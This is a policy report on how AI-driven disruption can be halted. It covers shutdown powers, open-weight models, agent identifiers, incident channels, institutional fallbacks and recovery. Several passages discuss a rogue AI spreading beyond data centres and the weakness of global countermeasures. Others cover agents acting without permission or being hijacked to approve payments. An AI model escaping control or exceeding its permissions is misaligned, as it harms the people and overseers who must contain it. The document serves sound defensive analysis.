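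Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of hardware-based location tracking as low in July 2025, so the software's spread is progress. The software would help an authority that had decided to close a particular data centre and needed to know which chips were inside.

### Networks and electricity

Blocking traffic is often the first thing a victim can do for itself. A security executive quoted by IT Brew considers a universal switch almost impossible today, so he advises organisations to control their own agents and keep outside agents away from their systems. Another recommends that organisations route their own agents' requests through a gateway that checks for sudden surges, unusually large data transfers or repeated permission refusals. An institution can act on these signs without knowing who built the model.

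A network operator further away can block the same agent from reaching many victims at once, but it knows less about what it is blocking. Encryption usually hides the content of the traffic, and several unrelated services may share one address. The agent may also return from another address. If the operator is abroad, an official may not know whom to call. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to find out who controls a mechanism and how to contact them before issuing an order.

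An emergency shutdown order is better directed at a data centre's operator than at its electricity utility. The utility knows how much power the site uses but not what the machines are doing. Cutting the supply affects every tenant, and may not stop the machines if the site has backup power. The operator can disconnect individual machines and switch off the backup power. A proposed amendment on emergency powers over data centres is before UK lawmakers.

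### RAND's assessment of the broadest measures

All these holders can act only on equipment they can find and reach. Barnett and colleagues think an AI system would be fairly straightforward to shut down while it stays inside data centres, but doubt that anyone could stop one that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if such an AI were spreading worldwide and threatening a catastrophe. It considers three measures with global reach that one country might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

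**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions high above the Earth can produce a pulse that damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions, spaced out in time. The damage would still be uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength tenfold. Data centres might survive while the public lost its electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

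**Shutting down the internet** could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating, but the internet has few central points of failure. One approach would require controlling nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would require disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links.

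Vermeer stresses that none of these internet measures would remove the AI from machines it already occupied. People would have to find and delete it without using the internet, while the same shutdown disrupted payments, public safety services and industrial controls.

One kind of specialised AI tool would copy itself across computers to use up the processing power a rogue AI needs, and another would find and delete the rogue AI. These tools would be more targeted than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but they remain speculative. They might escape control themselves, and nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent.

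Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis and focus on preventing one. He does not analyse local measures, though he thinks they are probably essential to any wider strategy. Where authorities can identify specific targets, he expects cutting power to a group of data centres to work better than an electromagnetic pulse. His findings are therefore much stronger evidence against relying on a global shutdown than against relying on the ordinary controls of a host or network operator.

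They also give institutions a reason to prepare for the possibility that no halt comes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack.

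## Copies, open models and many operators

Copies of one model or agent may run on more machines than any single cloud provider or network operator can reach. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, so anyone trying to shut it down would first have to find all of it.

Control can be spread across many parties for four reasons, and each needs a different response. The developer may have published the model, several clouds may serve it, different firms may have supplied parts of the agent, or the harm may come from many unconnected systems at once.

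### Published weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights. People can run it without an account with the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend and can't see what they ask the model to do.

Suppose a developer learns that people are using its open-weight model to send false claims to a benefits agency. It can take the file off its website and ask sites that host copies to do the same, which prevents some new downloads. Existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If the licence allows, the developer can withdraw permission to use the model. It then has grounds to sue anyone it can identify, but it can't switch off their machines. By contrast, OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone in April 2025 because it ran every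 copy itself.

Users also modify the models they download by training them further on their own data, compressing them to fit cheaper hardware or merging them with other models. Each derivative is a new file, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss it. Further training can also remove safeguards the developer built in. Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies are running, because one company may download the same file hundreds of times while another downloads it once and copies it to every office.

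Someone other than the user can still stop some of these copies. The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, so many users rent the hardware or pay a hosting company to run the model for them, and either provider can end the service. Smaller models run on a laptop, and usually only the laptop's owner can stop them.

Published models are also not far behind the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. The research organisation Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in May 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July, for cyber tasks only. If the gap stays that short, a developer that withdraws a dangerous capability gives potential victims a few months to fix their weaknesses before something similar is available to download. That delay doesn't help with many institutional disruptions, because older published models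 are already capable enough. They can write a plausible false claim, for example, so withdrawing the newest model would barely slow down someone sending thousands of such claims.

### The case for open models

People who depend on AI have good reasons to want a copy that nobody else can switch off. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 to comply with a US order, British users lost them too. A British hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it, regardless of what Washington or the developer decided. If every hospital ran its own copy, an attacker also couldn't disable them all by breaking into one company. NVIDIA sees that danger in a remote switch on every chip.

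An institution may also find it easier to halt its AI system if it runs its own copy of the model. A benefits agency can stop the model, restore an earlier version and examine the logs without waiting for a vendor. It also decides when to update, so a supplier can't suddenly change the model behind its decisions. But the agency has to handle security and monitoring itself.

Supporters and critics of open models can agree that nobody can recall them. It is harder to predict who will be running the copies when something goes wrong, and the harm depends on that. If most disruptions come from faults in institutions' own systems, copies that can't be recalled do little harm, because each operator wants its system to work and will stop it when it doesn't. But if most come from people who want the disruption to continue, the victims have to defend themselves. The case for publishing is therefore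 strong for a model whose worst likely misuse is a flood of letters, and much weaker for one that can break into hospital networks, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

### One model on several clouds

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private may still let other companies serve the model. Cloud companies sell access to other firms' models through their own platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The customer's account may then be with the cloud company, which issues the access keys and keeps its own records. A customer the developer has suspended may be able to open an account there and continue using the model.

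Splitting the work also makes misuse harder to notice. Suppose someone uses one model to generate 900 false claims a day, 300 through each of three services. Each service investigates any customer who generates more than 500 a day, so none of them investigates. The services could spot the pattern by comparing records, but they are competitors and owe their customers confidentiality.

A model is much easier to halt when only a few companies serve it, each under contract with the developer, than when its weights are published. The contracts can establish in advance who may request an emergency cutoff, what evidence they need and how quickly the others must comply.

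### Agents built from several firms' parts

An agent may combine one firm's model with another firm's harness, run on a third firm's machines, and reach email and payment systems through connectors from a fourth. Each supplier can withdraw its own part, but may not know what the whole agent is doing and may assume another supplier will act. Since the harness can often switch models, the best part to remove is one the agent can't easily replace, such as its login to a payment system.

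An institution can cancel that login only if it knows the agent exists. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways agents can arrive unnoticed: employees activate them, vendors deploy them, and they come built into other companies' software.

Many organisations would struggle to shut down even the agents they know about. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% said they had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Some of those organisations may have an untested method that would work, but they may not learn whether it does until an emergency.

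### Many systems and no culprit

Serious harm can also come from systems that are all working as intended. Suppose a city releases 200 permit appointments a day, and 5,000 residents each ask an AI agent to get the earliest one. Every agent checks the booking page every ten seconds, so the page receives 30,000 requests a minute and crashes, though no resident meant to overload it. Shutting down any 50 of the agents would reduce the traffic by 1%.

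The company behind a popular agent could make it check less often, but its customers would then lose appointments to users of rival products, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. The city is better placed to act because it can see all the traffic and set the rules. It could limit how often each resident may check, or allocate appointments by a daily lottery, which would remove the reason to keep checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of institutional design as a research priority, to encourage cooperation between agents that would otherwise pursue only their own users' interests.

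### How much activity a halt leaves running

A simple formula shows how much of a disruption continues after some of the holders have acted:

**activity remaining = 1 − the sum over holders of (share controlled × fraction actually stopped) + activity that moves to substitutes**

Every term is a fraction of the activity before the halt. If two holders, such as a developer and its cloud host, could stop the same copy, the formula should count that copy only once. The last term covers activity that stops in one place and resumes with another model, host or account.

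Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 AI-generated false claims a day, and the largest developer hosts the model behind 45% of them. If the developer blocks all of those, 5,500 a day remain. But if the senders of two-thirds of the blocked claims switch to other models within a week, they bring back 3,000 claims a day, and the agency receives 8,500.

Now suppose that other holders act as well.

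| Holder | Share controlled | Fraction stopped | Share of all claims stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 45% | 100% | 45% |
| Second developer | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Cloud hosts running open-weight copies | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| People running copies on their own machines | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 75% |

A quarter of the claims continue without interruption. If only a fifth of the stopped claims return, because the senders now have fewer services to turn to, they add back 15% of the original total. That leaves 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 of the original total, or 4,000 claims a day. Acting together, the holders cut daily claims by 60%, whereas the largest developer alone cut them by 15%.

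The agency has an advantage over all of them, because every claim has to pass through its intake, whichever model wrote it. If it makes claimants prove their identity first, and this blocks 90% of the false claims, 1,000 a day will remain. The senders can't take the blocked claims to a different agency. But the check will delay genuine claimants, some of whom will have trouble proving who they are.

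In a real incident, nobody would know these shares precisely. The substitution term also depends on how much time has passed, since few people will have switched models after an hour but many may have after a month. The formula measures activity rather than damage, and one agent with access to the payment system could do more harm than a thousand that can only fill in forms.

### Identifiers for agents

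Those who can halt AI-driven disruption could stop more of it if they could recognise the same agent in different places. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems outside the agents, which they compare to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. These systems would link actions to particular agents and the people or companies behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions.

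An identifier serves the first of these purposes. In a simple design, an issuer checks who operates an agent and gives the agent a digitally signed credential. The agent presents the credential to every institution it deals with, and the institution checks the signature and records the credential with each action. If some of the agent's claims turn out to be false, the institution can find its other claims and ask the issuer to contact the operator. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that an agent's identity should be separate from that of the person who launched it. An institution could then cut off the agent without locking out the employee who launched it.

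Identifiers work best when the operator is honest. A fraudster's agent can leave out the credential, present a stolen one or fill in a web form as a person would. An institution can refuse any agent without a credential, but first it has to tell agents from people, and stricter checks make its service harder for everyone to use.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace a suspicious agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model can then search its records for the canary and find the account. In the researchers' tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words worked almost every time when nobody tried to evade them. For operators who filter or reword what the agent reads, the researchers designed canaries that depend on meaning, which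 operators can't remove without making the agent worse at its task.

The method could make tracing considerably faster when an agent uses a commercial model. But when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no supplier whose records can be searched.

### Registers and the Stop Rogue AI Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want organisations to keep a register that lists the agents on their own systems and who is responsible for each. They introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, 2026, according to Gottheimer's office. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for keeping these registers. The standards would cover how to find every agent, verify who built and operates it, monitor it in real time and revoke its access at any moment.

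The bill would give NIST a year after becoming law to produce the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The sponsors say federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

These standards would help a benefits agency find an agent that an employee had connected to its case files, and cancel its access. They would help much less against false claims from outside, because the agents writing them run on other people's computers and would not appear in the agency's inventory. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell domain-name services. Infoblox's chief legal officer welcomed the bill's preference for standards that use existing internet infrastructure such as the domain name system. Both companies could gain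 business from this preference, though it may well be a sensible technical choice.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a public registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, with rules that let regulators act quickly against products that betray consumers' trust, according to a summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The bill would also guarantee people's agents secure access to certain large online platforms. Warner introduced it on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If many platforms consulted the registry, removing an agent from it could cut off the agent's access to all of them, but removal would not affect an agent that never sought official access.

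### Revocation lists and incident contacts

Suppliers could also share a revocation list, a record of identifiers they no longer accept. If one cloud service suspended an agent, the others would refuse it too. In the earlier example of 900 claims a day, one investigation could then stop the sender at all three services, but only if the sender had used the same verified identity at each.

Web browsers have long used similar lists to reject website certificates that are no longer trustworthy, with mixed results. A list has no effect on software that doesn't check it, and browsers have often accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the service that would confirm its status. With a list of agents, a banned operator could also return under a new name unless the issuers checked identities carefully. A mistaken entry could cut an innocent agency off from every participating supplier at once,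 so the list would need a fast appeals process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

Incident contacts need no new technology. Each developer, host and large institution would publish an address, and staff with the authority to act on reports would monitor it at all hours. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence about the July intrusion, and such contacts might have let them combine it sooner. But a contact can't make a reluctant company report what it knows. OpenAI could already email Services Australia, and it waited four weeks to do so.

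### Orders and borders

A government's order binds only the people and companies within its reach, usually those with staff, offices or assets in the country. An order can still have effects abroad, as it did when Anthropic, an American company, withdrew its two models. The US government could not get the same result with an open-weight model running in dozens of countries on machines whose owners have no American ties.

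In the benefits example, if the second developer and the hosts of half the open-weight copies in the cloud were abroad, a domestic order would stop at most 50% of the false claims instead of 75%. This assumes the hosts it reached were as effective as before. More of the stopped activity would probably return too, because the senders could switch to the foreign services.

According to Quartz (2026), the US government was considering in July 2026 whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to China's most capable models. The American limits would affect only companies subject to US law. The Chinese curbs could keep future models from being published, but they wouldn't remove copies already downloaded abroad.

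To stop an operator abroad, a government usually needs the help of the government there. Common rules would make this easier, but they look unlikely soon. Axios reports that at a G20 gathering in early September, US officials pressed the other members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. The United States and China have been working towards the more modest goal of warning each other about incidents.

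### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in California in 2023, and their leaders authorised further talks in Switzerland the following year. Those talks went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as largely theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But in November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

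After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 25 the White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one refers to AI. The White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

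In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another possible trigger, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

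Suppose that, in a case like Chan's, the hospital is in China and the agents are running on an American cloud. The hospital reports the attack to Chinese officials, who use the channel to alert their American counterparts. American officials then have to find the cloud provider and persuade or order it to stop the agents. The channel could save days of tracing, but it gives neither government new power over the operator. It would also be far less useful against a deliberate attack by one of the two governments, which would have little reason to identify itself.

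The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the two countries' agreement for consultations on military safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in taking part.

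By November the plans were only slightly more specific. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents on November 10. He also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release. The channel's details were still unsettled when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

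The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. That agreement covers the two governments' own use of AI, so it would not help a hospital in one country get agents in the other shut down.

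## Institutions that depend on AI: stopping, falling back and restoring

An institution that uses an AI system is often the first to see the damage when something goes wrong. A benefits agency has the claim files, and a bank can see its payments. Each can also stop its own system without waiting for a court or a supplier. How quickly it can do so depends mostly on what it has prepared.

### What an institution needs in place

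Staff can't stop a system they don't know about, so an institution needs an inventory of its AI agents. Forvis Mazars' *When AI goes rogue* recommends recording each agent's purpose, owner and permissions, and the data and systems it can reach. The inventory becomes outdated when somebody connects a new agent without adding it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, therefore advises organisations to compare the inventory regularly with the agents actually running. It also advises them to refuse access to any unlisted agent, which gives employees a reason to register theirs.

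The institution also needs a named person who is authorized to stop the system at any hour without calling a meeting. Technical staff know how to disconnect it, while managers know what an interruption would affect, so Gulf News suggests agreeing in advance who may order a stop and who may approve a restart. These can be different people. For example, a bank might let one duty officer stop a payment agent but require two senior managers to restart it.

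An institution should be able to withdraw each of an AI agent's permissions separately. If a bank's agent reads invoices, drafts payments and releases them through a single login, cancelling that login stops all three tasks. With a separate login for each task, the bank can withdraw the agent's permission to release money and let it keep drafting payments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that some systems check an agent's permissions only at startup. An agent on such a system could keep using a permission after an administrator had withdrawn it, so the system should check permissions at every request.

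Finally, the institution needs a fallback. An executive quoted by ITPro recommends finding alternative models so that no important process relies on a single supplier. This works if the first model is unavailable, but not if the fault is in the institution's own instructions or data, because the second model would receive them too. A manual process covers both cases, but it requires enough trained staff and a way for them to access records without the AI software.

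### The UK's advice on emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre was responding to several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. It says an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on its agents immediately, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

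The centre also advises cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model, which would help contain any other programs the agent had started.

Much of the advice concerns limits that make an emergency stop easier. Agents should always run in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can reach. The centre grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model running locally. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practical. Logs should be tamper-proof where possible, so that investigators can trust them.

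Turner also reports a suggestion that organisations may want to run agents only during office hours at first, when people are available to notice a problem and decide what to do. Another is that they should make their agents' outside traffic easy to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that a stranger can look up. If OpenAI's agents had been that easy to identify in July 2026, Hugging Face could have called the operator within hours.

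The advice isn't binding, and the centre plans to replace it with formal guidance. Judging by the Kiteworks survey, many organisations are probably far from meeting the current advice.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires some of these precautions for "high-risk" systems. This category covers many institutional uses of AI, including decisions on access to essential services and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment and law enforcement.

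*Article 14 human oversight* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a payment system, a safe state would mean that no payment is left half made. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

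Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use. They must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

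A benefits agency that found that its system was wrongly refusing disabled claimants would therefore have to stop using it, without waiting for an order. But the duty depends on the agency noticing and admitting the problem, and neither article requires the agency to keep enough staff to do the work by hand.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes affect both developers and deployers. Systems already on the market may have longer, under a grace period discussed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on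 AI has been published*. Until the new dates, these articles don't require a European agency to suspend a faulty system, though it may choose to.

### An agent that has already sent payments

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that handles an organisation's purchasing. To save time, managers have given it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets them change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices the attack for a while.

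Suppose staff stop this agent after it has prepared 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. The payments will be in several different states.

| State | Payments | Where staff find them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued, not yet sent | 200 | The agent's software and task scheduler | Hold them |
| Pending at the bank | 300 | The bank's list of unsettled payments | Ask the bank to hold or cancel them |
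| Completed | 380 | Bank statements | Ask for the money back, and sue if necessary |
| Completed, with onward effects | 120 | Suppliers' systems and the institution's own records | Seek the money and also stop whatever the payment set off |

Staff should deal with the pending payments first, because the bank may settle them at any moment. Queued payments can wait if the scheduler has also stopped. A payment in the last group might have caused a supplier's ordering system to ship goods automatically. The institution can't see inside that system, so someone has to contact the supplier.

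If staff hold every payment that hasn't settled, they catch 50 of the 100 fraudulent payments and delay 450 legitimate ones. The other 50 fraudulent payments have already settled, and recovering them depends on banks and recipients who may not cooperate.

When the agent is restarted, it may find invoices with no confirmation of payment and pay them a second time. Engineers can prevent this by giving each instruction a unique reference number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed. Staff should also finish sorting the old payments before the restart, or the agent may resume some of the fraudulent ones.

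A deliberate delay makes more payments reversible. If a bank holds every payment instruction for four hours and staff detect a fraud within that time, they can cancel all the fraudulent payments. Urgent payments would then need a separate route with human approval.

### Restoring records and reversing actions

Staff need to know what an agent did before they can repair the damage. A log records each action in order, ideally with the instruction that led to it. When several agents share a task, their separate logs may not show which one caused an error, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a single log of all exchanges between agents. They also advise that agents be unable to edit the logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

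A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's data at one moment. Restoring one is quick, but it removes every legitimate change made since. If an agency discovers on Thursday that an AI agent has been corrupting its records since Tuesday, restoring Monday night's copy will also erase three days of legitimate updates, such as changes of address. Staff can restore those updates from the log if it distinguishes the agent's changes from everyone else's.

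Restoring a database doesn't recover money already paid out or letters already sent. For these, the institution needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. The simplest example is a refund, which Australia gave to people wrongly charged under robodebt.

Garcia-Molina and Salem set out the general method in *Sagas* (1987), a paper on databases. They divide a long process into steps (T1, T2, T3...) and pair each step that may need undoing with a compensating action (C1, C2...). If the process fails at T3, the system runs C2 and then C1, undoing the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose staff stop an agent after it has reserved part of a budget (T1) and signed a contract (T2), but before it pays the deposit (T3). They would cancel the contract (C2) before releasing the reserved money (C1), because the institution might still owe that money until the contract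 ended.

Compensation doesn't restore the exact previous situation. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and someone else may have claimed that part of the budget. Some acts have no adequate compensation. An agency can't make a stranger forget a confidential medical file, and a correction can't give back the months a person spent in prison or the home they lost because a benefit stopped.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations classify agents' actions by likely impact and reversibility, and require human approval before any action where an error would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent making that decision could misjudge a serious action as minor and proceed without approval.

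### The cost of stopping

Even when a halt is technically simple, it leaves work undone:

**backlog = (new cases a day − cases staff can handle a day) × days stopped**

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day, its AI system decides all of them, and its staff could handle 300 by hand. The system refuses 200 claims a day, 40 of them wrongly. If the agency stops the system for ten days, it prevents 400 wrongful refusals but accumulates a backlog of 7,000 claims. If the repaired system can then decide 1,200 claims a day, clearing the backlog will take another 35 days.

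Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose a benefit wrongly than to receive it several weeks late. A claimant with no savings could suffer badly from either.

The agency could avoid most of the dilemma with a narrower halt, letting the system approve claims but sending all 200 daily refusals to staff. Staff can handle 300 a day, so no backlog forms. If they catch every error, they prevent the same 400 wrongful refusals. This assumes that the approvals are sound and that staff examine each refusal instead of accepting the system's answer.

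The harm from a shutdown also depends on how long it lasts. The legal commentary *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent signs up new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. The firm would probably bear the losses itself, because suppliers' contracts usually allow suspension without liability. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, let Anthropic suspend service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for a customer's resulting losses.

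### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to recover

Restoration can take a long time even after a quick halt, as a failure unrelated to AI showed. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The company says it released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

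Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. Many of those that had downloaded it crashed each time they started, before they could receive a correction over the network. Technicians had to start these machines in a recovery mode, often one at a time, and delete the file. Machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike's chief executive reported on July 25 that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. That recovery took over a hundred times as long as withdrawing the file.

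Institutions hit by the same fault recovered at very different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while other large US airlines returned to normal sooner. Delta said its crew-scheduling system had trouble catching up with the changes. CrowdStrike disputes how much of Delta's delay it was responsible for.

An AI service that runs on a supplier's servers would usually be easier to restore, because the supplier can repair it centrally. Wrong decisions could be harder to repair than crashed computers, because they are harder to find. The comparison with crashed computers is closest for AI software that runs on many separate machines, each of which may need its own repair.

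### When an AI service goes down

Hosted AI services have had long outages too. On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring tool overloaded OpenAI's systems, and all its services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's incident report, engineers identified the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the tool quickly because the overload had blocked the control system they needed. An institution's emergency controls could fail in the same way if they run through the system they are supposed to stop.

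Italy's data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in the country from the end of March 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries to measure the effect of the sudden loss. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for evading censorship rose, which suggests that some people got around the block.

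*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, found more mixed results using data on more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so neither study shows how an office would cope after relying on AI for years.

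### Skills that fade

A fallback that worked when the AI system was new may not work later, because people lose skills they don't practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

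The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. But it did measure how well experienced staff perform when the AI is off, which is the ability that matters most for a fallback.

New staff may never learn the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others. Participants who used it to ask for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The study was small and covered one short task, but it suggests that an institution can preserve some skills through the way its staff use AI.

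### How dependence weakens the power to stop

Suppose the benefits agency, after several years of using its system, has let experienced caseworkers leave and can now handle only 100 claims a day by hand. A ten-day halt would create a backlog of 9,000 claims instead of 7,000. The narrower halt would also no longer work properly, because it would send 200 refusals a day to a team that can review only 100.

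The agency's managers, and any regulator or judge who could order a halt, have the same authority as before. But each of them now has to weigh the wrongful refusals against the larger number of people who would wait for money if the system stopped, and may reasonably decide to leave the faulty system running while engineers repair it. Officials can therefore justify a halt only for more serious faults than before.

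This rewards agencies that keep no fallback. Such an agency can argue truthfully that a halt would be too harmful, while one that paid to keep its caseworkers would have to stop. Regulators could avoid this by requiring institutions to have a tested fallback before they hand an important process to AI, and by checking the fallback every year. Some regulators already have related powers. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that British rules for critical infrastructure and other sectors require organisations to withstand foreseeable disruptions, and argues that losing an AI service has been foreseeable since Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026.

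Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend listing the loss of access to advanced AI in national risk registers and addressing it in purchasing terms. They also favour running such models locally. That would reduce the risk of an unwanted halt, but an agency whose own system was faulty would still need people who could do the work without it.

Aviation offers a precedent for maintaining those skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. A benefits agency could likewise process a sample of claims by hand every month, which would keep caseworkers in practice and give managers a current figure for how many claims the agency could handle without the AI.

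## Government shutdown orders under existing law

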